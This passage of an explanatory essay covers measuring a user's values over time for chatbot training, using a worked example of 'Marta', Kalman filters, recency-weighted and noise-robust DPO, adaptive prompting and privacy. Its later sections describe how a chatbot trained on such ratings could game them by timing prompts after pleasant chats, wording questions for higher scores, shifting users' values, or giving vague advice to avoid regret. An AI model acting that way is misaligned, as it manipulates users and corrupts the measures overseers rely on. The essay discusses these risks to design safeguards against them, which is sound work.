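But very short bursts are a poor way to detect change. Even with 21 reports a week, Marta's averages for two weeks would typically differ by about 0.51 if her lasting value never changed, mostly because of the 0.10. A fall from 3.4 in January to 2.9 in April could therefore easily happen without a lasting change. If her July and October averages are also near 2.9, a lasting change is more likely, though her job may have changed instead. The developer can check by comparing only the forms she filled in after talking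 to customers.

Bursts can also help separate the effects of repeated asking from slower change. Tamburri and colleagues tested 304 older adults in several sessions every year and measured how consistent their reaction times were. They used a three-level statistical model to estimate change between sessions, change between years and differences between people together. On a simple task, people stayed equally consistent from session to session but became less consistent over the years. On a harder task, they became more consistent with practice within each year but did not change across years. Similarly, if Marta's ratings fall during each week and recover by the next burst, she is probably getting tired of the form.

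Lee and Almeida (2025) say in *From Daily Life Processes to Long-Term Health* that researchers still underuse burst designs. For values, the three one-week waves of data that Skimina and colleagues collected for their 2021 paper could let us replace the invented 0.10 with a real figure.

### Follow-ups and corrections

Two weeks after Marta rates a chatbot's advice about her brother, she sees the conversation again and gives it a second rating, much as BITE's users did. The delay gives her time to find out whether the advice worked and lets any passing effect of the conversation fade.

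Such effects can extend to people's values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (September 2026), Rahman, Sadek and Desai had 200 American adults write advice for people facing three real dilemmas. Before advising on the second, some participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed AI-written text. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend a decision or promote any values. Afterwards, participants who had talked to a chatbot gave more priority to personal values, especially achievement and power, than those who had read the text. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 scale points (d between 0.37 and 0.51). After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

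A developer who measured values only right after the conversation would have recorded a priority that faded within one task. But a short delay isn't always enough. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, designed to change people's values, that still had detectable effects four weeks later.

At the end of the year, Marta first ranks honesty, helping and freedom herself. The developer then shows her the ranking inferred from her forms and the moments it is based on. Freedom may be at the bottom because nobody challenged hers all year, and she may move it up. The developer keeps both rankings because it is useful to know both what she says she values and which values come up in her daily life.

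Krupskis (2023), in *Designing Graphical User Interface To Elicit Personal Values*, tested a correction step like this on 15 people aged 19 to 24. Software turned their answers into weights. These showed, for example, how much choosing water over a sugary drink served a participant's health or social acceptance, both in general and at a party. On a call, participants then changed any weights that looked wrong. They changed a median of six weights after comparing two options at a time on a graphical screen, and a median of zero after answering questions about one option at a time.

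However, the median was also zero for a text version that used comparisons. Krupskis suspects that differences in how researchers ran the sessions affected the results. Few corrections may therefore mean that the weights were right, or only that nobody encouraged people to object. The study is a bachelor's thesis with placeholders for two of its p-values, so it is weak evidence either way. It also didn't follow anyone over time, although it was meant to help software keep up with changing values.

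Researchers have tried most parts of the scheme separately, but often on something other than values.

| Part of the scheme | Tried with values? | Where else researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated anchor questions | Partly, as repeated moral choices about kidney patients | Opinion surveys, chatbot ratings |
| Reworded versions | Yes, as parallel questionnaires in Rahman and colleagues' experiment | Ratings of harmful requests |
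| Random start dates | No known test | Anxiety, mood and physical symptoms |
| A group asked rarely | No known test | Health behaviour |
| Separate bursts | Yes, in three one-week waves in Poland | Stress, health and ageing |
| Delayed follow-ups | Yes, from one task later to more than a year later in Rokeach's experiments | Ratings of chatbots and purchases |
| Seeing and correcting the result | Yes, but only in small studies such as Krupskis's and *AI and My Values* | Personalised software |

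### Following a value that moves

Averaging the four weeks assumes that Marta's lasting value stays put all year. If it might move, the developer can use a Kalman filter, a standard method for following a changing quantity through noisy measurements. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, describe how it works. After each answer, it moves its estimate part of the way towards that answer:

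new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (answer − old estimate)

learning rate = (uncertainty + drift) / (uncertainty + drift + noise)

Uncertainty is the variance of the error in the current estimate. Drift is the variance the value gains between prompts, and noise is how widely answers scatter around the value at any given time. The developer has to assume figures for drift and noise or estimate them from the data.

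Suppose two developers both start with an estimate of 3.2 for honesty and noise of 0.90. One thinks values hardly change and sets the drift at 0.01. After many answers, the uncertainty settles at 0.09, so the learning rate is 0.10/1.00, or 0.1. The other sets the drift at 0.45, which leads to an uncertainty of 0.45 and a learning rate of 0.90/1.80, or 0.5. Marta then gives five answers of 2 in a row.

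| Assumed drift | Learning rate | Estimate after one answer of 2 | After five answers of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.08 | 2.71 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 2.60 | 2.04 |

The developer who assumed little drift treats most of the fall as noise, while the other concludes from the same answers that Marta now cares much less about honesty. In the long run, the learning rate depends only on the ratio of drift to noise, as *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* explains, so doubling both would not change that rate.

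The data can help somewhat in choosing that ratio. Drift and noise both make answers more scattered, but Piray and Daw point out that drift also makes consecutive answers more alike, whereas noise makes them less alike. They built a model that uses this difference to estimate both at once. In their simulations, a learner that could recognise only one of the two attributed the effects of both to that one.

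That research was about how people and animals learn about rewards, where family troubles aren't a factor. But if Marta's father is ill for five days, her answers on those days will resemble each other, and a simple filter will treat the resemblance as drift. The developer could add a third component for states that last a week and then fade, but would need several bursts to tell such states from lasting changes.

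A more ambitious approach is to track someone's state while also learning what they want. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) treats a user's beliefs, goals and mood as a hidden state that a chatbot can infer only from text and clicks. Errors in tracking that state can grow over time, and the paper's guarantee against this holds only under conditions on how the state changes and how clearly the text and clicks reveal it. The result is mathematical, so a developer would still need to check whether real users meet those conditions.

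### Recent choices and noisy choices

Developers more often have choices between replies than ratings of values. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted direct preference optimisation so that older choices count for less. At the present time T, a choice made at time t gets this weight:

weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and time is measured in weeks, a choice from last week counts fully, one made ten weeks before that counts 35%, and one from a year ago counts less than 1%. Applied to ratings, this would work much like a Kalman filter with a learning rate of 0.1, since each new week reduces the influence of older ones by a tenth. The developer sets the rate of forgetting directly instead of deriving it from assumptions about drift and noise. There is only one γ, so the method discounts Marta's views on honesty as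 fast as her taste in emojis.

Heavy discounting can undo the benefit of separate bursts. With γ at 0.9 and 13 weeks between bursts, about three-quarters of the weight goes to the latest burst. If her father was ill that week, his illness would again dominate the result.

Son and colleagues' method clearly beat standard ones when preferences in the data had changed, and matched them when preferences hadn't. But the researchers created the changes themselves, for example by switching partway through from one reward model's preferences to another's, and didn't follow people whose preferences changed.

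Noise-robust training makes the opposite assumption, that a person's preferences stay fixed while some recorded choices flip at random. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) adjusts the training to cancel these flips on average. If Marta prefers the frank reply 80% of the time but hits the wrong button on a fifth of her taps, the record will show her choosing it 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A developer who knows the error rate can work back to 80%. The method performed better than ordinary training on noisy labels in tests on film-review sentiment and on a dataset of helpful and harmless replies.

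Now suppose Marta picks the frank reply in 40 of her first 50 comparisons and in only 10 of her last 50. Ordinary training would estimate that she prefers it half the time. Strong recency weighting would estimate about 20%. Correcting for random flips would leave the 50% estimate unchanged, because flips are equally likely in both directions. If Marta changed her mind and stands by the change, 20% is right. If she got tired and started tapping whichever reply was shorter, the best estimate is 80%, and none of these methods produces it.

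*Moral Change or Noise?* suggests reweighting for legitimate changes and noise-robust training for random ones. A developer can't tell from choices alone which kind occurred, but Marta's anchor questions, follow-ups and corrections could help. If her choices change while her anchor ratings hold steady, and she later says she was exhausted, the developer has a reason to discard the last 50 choices.

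### Letting software choose the questions

A fixed schedule wastes some of Marta's time because it repeats questions about things that haven't changed. *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (Ahmadi, Shi and Banad, September 2026) presents software that chooses which six of 18 questions to ask next and how long to wait, from half an hour to 12 hours. A simple statistical model proposes the questions and the delay, and a small language model makes the final choice and explains it.

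The researchers tested it on records from March 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdown, when 79 students in the Netherlands answered questions about their moods and activities four times a day for two weeks. The software used a student's answers up to a given moment to choose the next questions and how long to wait before asking them, and the researchers scored those choices against the student's next answers. Over 75 moments, its questions scored 0.83 out of 1, compared with 0.58 for questions picked at random. The statistical model alone scored 0.85, so adding the language model made the choices slightly worse. The chosen delays scored 0.82, only slightly better than the 0.78 for always waiting 12 hours.

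One of the paper's authors, who knew the study's aims, also reviewed 22 pairs of responses and preferred the full system to an untrained version of the language model in 15 cases, with two ties. Nobody has yet answered prompts on the schedule the software would choose, so the study can't show whether people would find it less tiring or skip fewer prompts.

The scoring rule would also have to be rewritten to measure values. It gives the most credit to questions whose answers are about to change, which makes sense for tracking depression. But with Marta, it would favour questions about whatever was least stable in her.

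Adaptive timing can distort averages too. Suppose Marta rates the importance of helping at 4 on difficult evenings, which make up 20% of her time, and at 2 otherwise. Her average over all her time is 2.4. If the software prompts her four times as often on difficult evenings, half of her answers will come from them and the measured average will rise to 3.0. The developer can correct this by giving answers from difficult evenings a quarter of the weight of the others, or by sending some prompts at random times and using only those to estimate averages.

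### Evaluating before training

Suppose the developer now has a year of follow-ups and wants to train on them. In the August 2026 version of their paper proposing an optional chatbot mode for long-term well-being, Anderson and colleagues suggest that companies first use voluntary follow-ups, days or weeks after a conversation, only to evaluate chatbots. Companies could train on them later, where research has validated them.

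The order matters because a flawed measure does more harm in training than in evaluation. Suppose the follow-up asks Marta whether she regrets taking the chatbot's advice. If the question is badly worded, a developer who uses the answers to compare two finished chatbots may draw a wrong conclusion, which someone can correct. But if the developer trains on the answers, the chatbot may learn to give advice so vague that nobody could regret it, and the measure would seem to be working because regret had fallen.

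Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal. The least demanding scores single replies on features that psychologists link to well-being, such as offering emotional support without endorsing everything the user says. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict better outcomes. A more demanding option is to train a model to predict a conversation's outcome from its first part. The most demanding is to compare whole conversations by their results, such as which left people with less regret, because someone has to wait for those results.

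They don't specify how much evidence would count as validation. For Marta's scheme, a reasonable minimum would be that her follow-up ratings predict what she still endorses several months later better than her immediate ratings do. The developer should also keep at least one measure out of training permanently, because a chatbot trained on a measure may score well on it without having the quality it is meant to measure. Anderson and colleagues want companies to repeat the same evaluations after every major update, which would help reveal this problem.

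### Burden and privacy

At half a minute each, Marta's 84 forms take only 42 minutes over the year, and the anchors, follow-ups and final review might add another hour. Getting people to come back four times is harder, and dropout could bias the later bursts. A developer could learn how much the wording and the prompts matter from a few hundred volunteers, without putting every user through this.

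Privacy is a more serious problem. Marta's record would show when her father was ill, how she treats her customers and on which days she cared least about telling the truth. An insurer or an angry customer could use that information. In *AI and My Values*, 18 of the 20 participants thought the map of their conversations was accurate, and 17 worried about companies using the technology to build profiles of people's values. One said the chatbot had seemed like a person but "was taking notes" in the background. Participants often wanted an accurate picture for themselves but wanted to limit what employers, friends or family could see.

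Anonymity doesn't easily solve this, because the developer has to link Marta's January and October answers to compare them, and has to be able to reach her so she can correct her profile. Deleting the forms after each burst and keeping only averages would protect her, but then she couldn't check why freedom came last. A better compromise might be to keep the forms on her phone and send the developer only summaries. Ahmadi and colleagues note that small open-weight models can run locally, which makes this more practical than it used to be.

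To the objection that long-term measurement invites surveillance, Anderson and colleagues answer that follow-ups should be voluntary and collect as little as possible, and that companies already train chatbots on engagement and similar measures that nobody audits. The second point is a fair criticism of current practice, but it doesn't make a year of records about someone's values safe to store. Engagement data may show that Marta talked to a chatbot at midnight, but her forms would help explain what she was worried about.

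### When the system can influence the answers

Training on Marta's answers can reward a chatbot for changing them. The risk is greater if the chatbot also sends the prompts, since it could learn to ask for ratings right after a pleasant conversation or to word the questions to get higher scores. Adaptive prompting would make both easier.

The effects of deliberate influence can last longer than the brief shift that Rahman and colleagues found. They describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which chatbots tried to change people's moral judgements. Five minutes of conversation shifted those judgements for two weeks, while neutral conversations had no effect. Neither experiment involved a chatbot trained on the answers it influenced, so the two experiments show that such influence is possible but not how often training would produce it.

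Asking Marta whether she felt influenced would probably not reveal much. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people's impressions of the chatbot didn't predict whose values shifted. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, people found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing.

The developer can reduce the risk by having separate software send the prompts at random times and by keeping the anchor answers out of the chatbot's training data. To detect any remaining influence, the developer could randomly assign some users to a version of the chatbot that is never trained on anyone's answers. Suppose both groups rate honesty 3.2 in January, but in October users of the retrained chatbot rate it 2.8 while the other group still rates it 3.2. Since both groups received the same prompts, the retraining is the likely cause, and the developer should not use the October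 answers to train the next version.
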